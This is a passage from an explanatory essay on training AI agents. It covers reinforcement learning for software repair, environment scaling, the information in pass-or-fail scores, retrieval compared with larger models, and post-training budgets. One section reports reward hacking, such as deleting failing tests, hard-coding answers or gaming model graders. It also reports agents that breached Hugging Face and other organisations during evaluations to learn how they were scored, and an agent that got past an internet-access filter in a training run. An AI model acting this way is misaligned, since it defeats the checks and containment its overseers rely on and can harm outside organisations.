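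In April 2026, Meta launched the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to record how its employees use their computers and train its models on the data. It paused the programme in June after staff objected.

The experiments with video show why such a programme is attractive. A key logger captures the actions that inverse dynamics models miss most often, and employees carry out whole tasks with real consequences instead of demonstrating features for an audience. A thousand employees working a 40-hour week would produce 40,000 hours of labelled video in one week, as much as Standard Intelligence had from its contractors. But people at one company tend to use the same internal tools for similar jobs, so judging by the robot study, a model would probably learn much less from their second week of recordings than from a first week at another company.

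## Learning from the model's own attempts

Recordings of clerks show a model what people did, but not what its own choices would have led to. Reinforcement learning provides this information by scoring the model's own attempts. Much of the published work on agents uses software repair because tests can score a repair automatically.

### One bug, four attempts

Suppose the company's finance system has a bug that makes the tax report wrong by a cent when a claim is in a foreign currency. Once a programmer has fixed it, a developer can turn it into a training task by restoring the old code and keeping the tests that came with the fix. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline that checks such tasks. It confirms that at least one test fails on the old code, that the fix makes every failing test pass, and that the fix doesn't break any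 test that passed before.

Training then repeats this loop:

1. The software starts several identical copies of the old code, each in its own container.
2. In each copy, the model searches files, edits them and runs programs until it declares the repair finished. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The software runs the tests. An attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
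4. The software compares each score with the average for the group.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the usual formula for step 4:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

A_i is the advantage of attempt i, r_i is its score, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one attempt rounds only the final total and passes, while three others round too early and fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two of the four had passed, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model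 learns nothing from the group.

In step 5, training lowers this loss (without the corrections that large systems add):

L = − Σ_i A_i Σ_t log p(a_i,t | everything before it in attempt i)

This is the behaviour-cloning loss with each attempt's term multiplied by its advantage. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. But every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless file search in the successful attempt also becomes more likely. This evens out only over many attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed ones.

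Companies run this loop on a very large scale. For Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each adjustment of the weights used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $2.6 million. Generating the attempts and adjusting the weights each accounted for about 44% of that, and grading for the remaining 13%. The model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7, and its reinforcement learning cost $0.9 million.

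### More environments

A developer can expand the training with more attempts at the same tasks, new tasks in the same software, or new software with different rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, calls these trajectory, task and environment scaling. For the expense assistant, these might be more attempts at one hotel claim, new claims for trains and trade fairs, and finance systems from other companies. The paper argues that agents need new environments to generalise, however many tasks they practise in one.

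*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. For each of about 2,000 themes, one agent collected real data from the web and another wrote tools for reading and changing it. To make a task, the software chose a plausible sequence of tool calls, ran it and recorded the result. A language model then wrote a request that the sequence would answer, so the right answer was known in advance. The quality check on the tools was lenient, since each had to pass only more than half of its own tests.

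The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different numbers of environments. Its average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest increases came between 10 and 500 environments, and environments beyond 500 added less.

About half of this rise comes from a single test of web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%. On a database test, it went from 4.8% to 19.9%. Many of the published scores on that test are multiples of 4.8%, which suggests that it has only 21 tasks, which would make the gain about three tasks. The starting scores are those of plain Qwen3-8B, but the trained models had imitated 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model before any reinforcement learning, so part of the rise probably comes from imitation. The increases between 10 and 500 environments are better evidence that variety helps.

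For software repair, *Skywork-SWE* (2025) found that scores were still rising at 8,209 training trajectories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) raised a model from 22% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified by training it on a large new collection of repair tasks. But the number of tasks alone doesn't reliably predict results. In the paper's comparison of two older collections, the much larger one gave slightly worse results. The larger collection, SWE-smith, consists of bugs that software and language models put into working code, and training on these may help less than training on bugs that programmers made by accident.

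### Longer attempts, more attempts and more computing

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning responds to these changes. They mostly used maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model and no tools, so their results may not carry over exactly to agents. They found that scores on held-out problems followed this curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

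C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the score at the start, A is the ceiling (not the advantage above), and C_mid is the computing that brings half of the possible gain. It is the same S-shaped curve that *EdgeBench* fitted to agents' progress over hours of work. In one comparison, the exponent B for the researchers' best method was about 2, which gives these values:

| Computing, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
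|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

When B is 2, a developer who has already used four times C_mid in compute has little left to gain from training the same model on the same problems. More compute is then useful mainly with new tasks, a better method or a different model. This helps to explain why laboratories buy so many environments.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run closely matched the results from the next 50,000, although that only doubles the compute. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

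Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first, but scores eventually leveled off at a higher point. Larger batches (more problems per adjustment) had the same effect. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stalled while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. With the batch size fixed, having the model attempt each problem 32 times instead of 8 made almost no difference.

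The number of attempts should matter more on hard tasks, because a group needs at least one success and one failure to be useful. If attempts are independent, this is the share of groups that have both:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Details of the method also matter. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no new training algorithm and credits its progress after pretraining to more data, tasks and attempts. These findings are compatible, because a developer can gain most from new tasks once the method is sound enough not to waste them.

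### Imitation before reinforcement

When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no successes and are useless for training, compared with only 19% when it succeeds on 10%. Developers therefore usually start with supervised training on generated trajectories. A stronger model attempts the tasks, and the model in training learns to predict its actions, as it would learn to predict a clerk's.

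This first stage can produce large gains. In *EnvScaler* (2026), training on trajectories from synthetic tool environments raised the average result of three models on each of three benchmarks, by 8.7, 4.3 and 11.6 points. Reinforcement learning improved the results further, but less reliably for small models, which the researchers consider more sensitive to errors in the reward scores. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified after the supervised stage and 33.4% after reinforcement learning.

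Some developers introduce trajectories even earlier. Xiaomi included them in a stage between pretraining and supervised training, so that the model would have more ways of solving a task to try later. According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories keep the logs of old reinforcement-learning runs and use them in this stage when training later models.

### How much can one score teach?

In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, and Ord estimates that about 3 of these are still new to the model late in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent may write a million tokens before it learns whether it passed.

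A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit. The exact amount depends on p, the chance of success:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and only 0.08 bits at 1%, because an expected failure provides little information. A success rate of 99% also gives 0.08 bits, so turning a good agent into a very reliable one is slow.

Pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token. Reinforcement learning that provides 1 bit per 10,000 tokens gives 30,000 times less per token, and if each attempt takes a million tokens, it gives 3 million times less. Xiaomi's attempts fall in between, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. If they were scored only as pass or fail, each would give at most 1 bit, or 330,000 to 450,000 times less per token than pretraining.

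Ord points out several weaknesses in his argument. It gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn. Bits also differ in value. Much of what pretraining teaches is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas test results are always relevant to repairing software. A score can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits this way. Xiaomi tries something similar by having a grader compare successful attempts, so that a clean repair scores higher than a clumsy one.

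Besides a score, an attempt produces responses from the environment, such as an error message or a changed file. Each can contain thousands of bits, and a developer can train the model to predict them too. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* proposed learning from these responses even without a reward.

The results so far suggest that each bit of information from scores is unusually valuable. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked very well, but suggests that it gives models less breadth, because it teaches a narrow skill in depth while pretraining improves thousands of skills at once. For example, DeepMind's program for the board game Go was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If Ord is right,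 new models will surprise their developers less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did with abilities they weren't trained to have.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training raises the share of bugs a model repairs from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to fix new kinds of bug, or it may now consistently fix bugs it used to fix half the time. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the original model matches the trained one when N is large, training mostly made the model more reliable.

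Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches that didn't depend on each other. Others needed a chain, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another by imitation of expert solutions to the same 200. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new problems of each kind:

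| Problems solved at least once | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A chain of two searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do on chained searches, but their evidence is weak. After training, the agent solved five problems that it hadn't solved before and failed one that it had. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. In maths, which wasn't part of the training, it gained three problems and lost three. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the problems counted as gains, since a problem it solves 1% of the time would go unsolved in 53% of tests with 64 attempts.

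The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The copy trained with reinforcement learning solved nine chained problems that the copy trained by imitation didn't, and the reverse happened only once. If the two copies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Since both trained on the same questions, learning from its own attempts probably helped the model more than copying an expert.

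Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

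To find out why, the researchers compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question from each Qwen model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16. On one programming problem, all 16 original solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster search.

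This doesn't prove that the faster search was new to the model, because 16 solutions can easily miss a rare strategy. Suppose training raises the chance that an attempt uses a working strategy from 0.01% to 1%. The chance of seeing that strategy at least once in 1,024 attempts then rises from 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already produce it before training. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that such shifts can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves without adding any strategy.

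For a company that runs its coding agent once per bug, a repair that appears once in 10,000 attempts is practically useless, so it matters little whether training makes a rare skill common or teaches a new one. The distinction matters more for Ord's argument. Choosing among three known strategies takes at most 1.6 bits of information, so a few scores may be enough. Building a skill the model lacks could take far more information, and scores alone would supply it very slowly.

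### Beyond the trained tasks

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models outside maths. Maths scores always improved, but results elsewhere were mixed. Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems, yet on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming but not with everything else. Imitation generally caused more forgetting, especially in Gemma, which got worse on every test outside maths after imitating solutions written by a Qwen model.

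Their explanation is that training changes the model's preferences among strategies, and these preferences carry over to problems that look similar. This helps if the same strategy works on those problems. But if maths training makes a model prefer deriving answers over trying out cases, for example, it may do worse on a puzzle that is easiest to solve by trying cases.

Agents transfer their skills best to similar tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks alone substantially improved scores on three separate tool-use benchmarks. The model trained in *Agent-World* improved at software repair and web research and got no worse at maths. But *QUEST* (2026), which compares agents that research questions on the web, found that existing open agents did poorly on tasks unlike those in their training. One of them scored highest on a benchmark that closely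 resembled its training data. The researchers conclude that an agent's abilities reflect how its developer generated its training data.

A model can also get used to one harness. An expense assistant that has only used a tool called "submit_claim", for example, might struggle when another company's tool has a different name. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers who add tasks and environments often keep the harness fixed, and proposes varying it as well. Xiaomi did this and reports that it helped its models generalise.

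Beren Millidge seems right that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice, and none of this evidence supports the fear that it teaches only the exact tasks in training. The evidence does support a milder version of Ord's claim. On the same panel with Patel, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that a new model amazes users but begins to seem dumb after a month, because its weak judgement in some areas delays the rest of the work.

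### Tasks that can run a thousand times

If skills transfer mainly to similar tasks, developers need environments for each kind of work they want a model to do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said computer use has progressed slowly because a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. Training compares each attempt with the group average, which is fair only if every attempt starts from the same state. If a thousand agents try to book the last hotel room on a live website, one succeeds and the other 999 fail for reasons unrelated to what they did.

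Software repair meets this condition easily. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub into 21,336 working tasks, a yield of about 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Another laboratory, Kimi, can run more than 10,000 copies of such coding environments at once.

Training a model to use computers requires replicas of websites and applications. According to the same analysts, a copy of one website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Three hundred copies would cost $6 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford, and a developer can reuse them for later models. But building the copies takes human labour, and some companies make it harder. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, and Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's agent.

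GPT-6 Astra completed more of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks than its predecessor, and did so faster, so models are now getting better at using computers. These scores can't refute Patel's explanation, however, because a benchmark must also be repeatable for models to be compared on it. They show that models can learn to use computers in settings that a developer can reset. A better test would compare progress on websites that have replicas with progress on live websites that don't, and include tasks where the agent's actions change what happens next.

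*Agent-World* supports Patel's expectation that models will eventually build the replicas. Its agents built nearly 2,000 environments, though these are databases and tools rather than screens. No such method exists yet for a court case or an election.

### Learning from deployed products

Data from real use could supply what replicas leave out. Kourabi and Patel say user data lets Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. They also think Google has an advantage because it can see how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet apps.

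A real session happens only once, and often nobody scores it. An employee who accepts the assistant's claim may have checked it or may have been in a hurry. DeepSeek addresses these problems by turning records of use into training environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes making tasks from failures that employees reported and from coding sessions by employees and partners. Once a developer has rebuilt the situation, the model can attempt it many times.

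This is still a long way from the continuous learning that Patel wants. Someone has to choose the failures, recreate the software in which each one occurred, and write a test. The method also works best for coding, where the files and tests are usually available. Customers may not want their records used, as with recordings of office work.

### When the model exploits the score

Training rewards whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developer wanted. A coding agent could delete the failing test, or write code that always returns the total the test checks for. Developers call this reward hacking. The advantage formula makes it worse on hard tasks, because it strongly reinforces any rare success, including one achieved by cheating. If 15 honest attempts fail and one attempt cheats and passes, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest failure gets −0.26.

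Hidden tests and write-protected test files prevent the simplest tricks. A grader that reads the whole attempt can detect others, and Xiaomi describes several layers of defence. But the grader is usually a language model too, and the model being trained may learn to get high scores from it without doing the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further, breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This happened in an evaluation rather than in training, but it shows how far agents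 may go to learn how they are scored.

The laboratories responded by pausing some of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused the training meant for deployed models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

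On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

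## Do the gains exceed those of a larger model?

Context, recordings and practice can all improve a model, but most experiments on them don't include a comparison with a larger model that cost the same. A complete comparison would take two copies of a model and spend the same amount on each, adding context or action data to the first and parameters to the second. The first copy's size, pretraining data and compute would stay fixed, so that they couldn't explain its gain.

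For the expense assistant, the company could run the same 100 claims through its present model with a search tool for the policy and through a rented larger model without one. It should also test the larger model with the search tool, because the two improvements may overlap.

Equal spending is hard to arrange because the costs arise at different times:

total cost = one-off cost + number of tasks × cost per task

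Training is a one-off cost, while a longer prompt, longer reasoning or a larger model makes every task more expensive. Given the same test scores, a company with 2 million claims a year could therefore be better off training a model, while one with 200 could be better off using a longer prompt or a larger model.

Qiu's rule is to vary one of the three budgets (training, decision-time computing and context infrastructure) and hold the other two fixed. Under this rule, experimenters who change more than one should report a mixed gain and list every budget that changed. For example, reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the weights and also leads the model to use more computing on each answer. Training a model to search changes all three budgets.

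Qiu also writes that if better context infrastructure brought no gain once the other two budgets were matched, there would be no reason to treat context scaling as a separate way of improving AI. Even a small gain would pass this test. In *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with a longer window and the same harness, so context did bring a gain. But spending the same money on more parameters could still bring a larger one.

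A larger model still lacks private or recent facts such as the hotel cap, so the comparison is informative only for material it could have learned in training.

### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

Public facts meet this condition because a model can either memorise them in training or look them up. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a searchable store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and code. For each question, a small search model found the three best-matching 256-word passages, and the software added them to the prompt.

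Llama-2-7B with a store of fewer than 100 billion tokens beat Llama-2-13B without a store on two tests of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It also beat the newer Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, a larger store helped every model, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. Results on medical exam questions were mixed.

Adding text to a store takes much less compute than training on it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while indexing takes about two, and the search model had only 177 million parameters. Indexing a token therefore took about 120 times less compute than training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. Indexing the whole store took less than 1% of the compute used to train Llama-2-7B, while training Llama-2-13B took about twice as much as training the 7B version.

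Given the same training compute, models with a store did better than models without one. But Shao and colleagues based this comparison partly on snapshots of unfinished training runs, which may perform worse than models that finish training with the same compute. The store could also contain text that a model had never trained on, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

The smaller model also loses some of its computing advantage in use, because three passages add about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. If the computing needed to read a prompt is proportional to parameters times tokens, Llama-2-7B with passages needs more than Llama-2-13B without them whenever the original prompt is shorter than about 1,200 tokens. Most trivia questions are much shorter than that, and the search takes computing too.

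Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, dealt with the problem of extra data by using the same text collections for pretraining and for retrieval. They trained five models and tested each with and without retrieval. They then fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more pretraining would match the gain. The last column below adjusts their estimates for the difference between each model's actual score and the curve:

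| Pretraining computing (FLOP) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in pretraining, as published | Adjusted for the curve's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times | 7.8 times |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times | 4.9 times |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times | 4.0 times |
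| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times | 4.0 times |

Every model with retrieval beat the next larger model without it, even though the larger model had used 2.5 to 4.2 times as much pretraining compute. This result doesn't depend on the fitted curve. It also held when the researchers limited retrieval to roughly the text the models had trained on, and when they removed passages that overlapped with the test questions.

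Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less valuable as models grow. The published drop to 2.9 times exaggerates the decline, because the curve predicts 77.7% for the largest model, which scored 76.3%. With this gap corrected, the benefit falls at first and then levels off at about four times. Both estimates of the benefit for the largest model, 2.9 and about four, also depend on extending the curve to almost three times the compute of any model in the study.

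*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fits a single scaling law to parameters, pretraining tokens and the size of the retrieval store. It also found that smaller models gain more from retrieval, as do models with less pretraining per parameter, on seven of nine benchmarks. A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, and a store 20 times larger added little. Enlarging the store therefore can't indefinitely substitute for enlarging the model.

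Retrieval did more than help models recall facts. For the largest model in the Fang study, it improved results as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3.5 on science and technical subjects, but by only 1.6 on the humanities. The researchers suggest that some material is hard to learn in pretraining, and that reading extra text may give the model more chance to process a question.

They also ran an experiment close to what Qiu asks for. They kept one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied retrieval and decision-time computing separately. The extra computing paid for several answers to each question, from which the software took the most common:

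| Test | Neither | Several answers | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 64.3% |

On MMLU, the separate gains of 3.7 and 6.1 points add up to 9.8, close to the 9.4 points gained by using both methods together, so the gains from context and decision-time computing hardly overlapped. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, retrieval raised the score from 1.5% to 74.0%.

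### A small agent against trillion-parameter models

The closest equivalent for action data is *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent that the laboratory says matches the performance of trillion-parameter models. Agents-A1 started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

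The training had three stages. In the first, the model imitated about 100,000 trajectories, averaging 45,000 tokens each, that covered web research, programming, science, following instructions and general tool use. In the second, the laboratory trained a specialist copy of the model for each field, some by imitation alone and some with reinforcement learning as well.

In the third stage, the general model attempted tasks itself while the specialist for that field assessed every token it wrote. This is on-policy distillation. Training lowers the following quantity at each token:

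Σ_u p_s(u) log [p_s(u) / p_t(u)]

Here p_s(u) is the probability that the general model (the student) gives to token u, and p_t(u) is the probability that the specialist (the teacher) gives to it. The sum covers the tokens to which the specialist gives the highest probabilities, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities match. The student gets a signal at every token instead of one score per attempt, which avoids much of the inefficiency that Toby Ord criticises in reinforcement learning.

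The paper compares the starting model, the model after imitation and the finished agent with three much larger ones. It lists all three as having over a trillion parameters, although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5. These are 12 of the 16 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 | After imitation | Agents-A1 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
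| SEAL-0 (web research) | 41.4 | 52.3 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 59.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 80.6 | 98.1 | 87.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine learning) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| HLE with tools (expert questions) | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| HiPhO (physics olympiads) | 37.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
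| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 64.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 2.5 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 26.0 | 37.3 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| MatTools (materials science) | 21.0 | 37.0 | 47.1 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 |

Agents-A1 beat all three larger models on five of the 16 benchmarks. On three of them (HiPhO and the two FrontierScience tests), it could use tools such as web search and code, while the larger models had none. The laboratory says it withheld tools from the larger models because its tool setup might harm models that had not trained with it. But on HLE, where the larger models also had tools, all three beat Agents-A1. The other two wins, on SEAL-0 and IFBench, are not affected by this difference in tools, though the lead over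 DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SEAL-0 is only 1.4 points.

The improvement over Qwen3.5 is much better evidence, because the two models have the same size and pretraining. Imitation produced nearly all of the gain on GAIA, but it also lowered the score on HLE by almost 6 points, which the last stage only just recovered. Training on long trajectories can therefore make a model worse at other kinds of work unless the developer corrects for it.

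This comparison has problems too. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, Qwen's developer reports a score of 81.2 for the starting model, but the laboratory measured 32.5 when it ran the test itself. Agents-A1 scored 79.8, which is 1.4 points below the developer's figure and 47.3 points above the laboratory's. The laboratory attributes the discrepancy to differences in the benchmark's code and setup. A Hugging Face user asked how such a small model could beat GPT-5.5. InternScience, which publishes Agents-A1 on the site, replied that the evaluation setup and harness matter just as much as training.

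The paper's title attributes the gains to a longer horizon, but none of the paper's experiments varied only the number or only the length of trajectories. Stronger models generated the trajectories, so Agents-A1 may have improved because of those models' knowledge rather than the trajectories' length. A cleaner test would train one copy of Qwen3.5 on short trajectories and another on the same number of tokens from long ones, with the same stronger model generating both sets.

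The paper doesn't report its total training compute. A rough estimate for the imitation stage is 8 × 10^19 operations (4.5 billion tokens × 3 billion active parameters × 6), about a thousandth of what Llama-2-7B's pretraining took. This estimate leaves out attention, the specialists, the final stage and the stronger models' work, which may have taken far more compute. Still, a developer with a good base model can evidently make large gains on chosen tasks with much less compute than a larger pretraining run would take. Whether a trillion-parameter model would gain as much from the same trajectories is unknown.

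### Later training on an unchanged base

Comparing successive models built on the same base comes closer to isolating the effect of later training. In October 2026 the same laboratory released Sage-A1.5, which it built on Agents-A1 without adding parameters. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes new training on programming, machine learning and science, and on the general skills of dividing work among parallel sub-agents and checking progress before continuing.

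The new model did better on 18 of 22 benchmarks, with an average gain of 6.7 points over all 22. Its score rose from 43.6 to 61.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair test, and from 43.9 to 65.2 on MLE-Bench-Lite, a machine-learning test. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6 and 77.3 on these, so the small model was still 3.4 points behind on the first and 12.1 behind on the second. All these comparisons come from the developer.

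Some of the gain came from the way the laboratory ran the tests. On BrowseComp, Agents-A1 had to stop after 300 turns. When Sage-A1.5 ran out of tool calls or context, the software cleared its context and let it start again, for up to five rounds. Sage-A1.5 scored 81.7 and Agents-A1 scored 75.5, but a model that gets more attempts should do better even with the same weights.

A comparison within one model family gives a more modest result. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on command-line tasks, then tested it on longer ones. With a limit of 10 steps, Qwen3-14B scored 22.0% before this training, and Qwen3-235B, which has 17 times as many parameters, scored 28.3%. A standard reinforcement-learning method raised the smaller model's score to 25.5%, and the paper's own method raised it to about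 the larger model's level.

Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, scored 53.3%, so training on similar tasks made up for some differences in size but not all. The small model's match with Qwen3-235B is also less surprising than it seems from the parameter counts, because Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters per token, compared with the small model's 14 billion, and had no special training for these tasks.

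The most commercially important case is OpenAI's. The analysts Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the similar base-model losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are consistent with it. They also say that Google, Anthropic and xAI gained significantly from more pretraining over this period, so pretraining and post-training were both producing gains.

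Even if the analysts are right, post-training includes much more than action data. OpenAI could also have improved its instructions, its human ratings and its tools. And o1 and its successors reason for much longer than GPT-4o did, which makes each answer more expensive.

### Dividing one training budget

A developer could split a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests how to divide it. The researchers stopped pretraining models of 20 million to 680 million parameters at 8 to 11 points and used reinforcement learning from each point onward. They could then see which split gave the best score for any total amount of computing.

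When the total amount of training is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning can't make up for weak pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% in the smallest model. But the results were mixed when the model had 16 attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once. In some of these cases, adding pretraining helped more than adding the same amount of reinforcement learning.

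These models are tiny, and the rising share may not continue. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies the same decision mathematically, with imitation as a middle stage. In its model, pretraining always takes the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

Commercial developers have divided computing between pretraining and post-training in very different ways. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. A complete budget should also include the computing used to score attempts, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) proposes. Leaving it out can understate the total when the grader uses a lot of computing.

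### How much comes from longer thinking?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without lengthening them, and it can teach the model to benefit from longer reasoning, which makes every later answer more expensive. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base.

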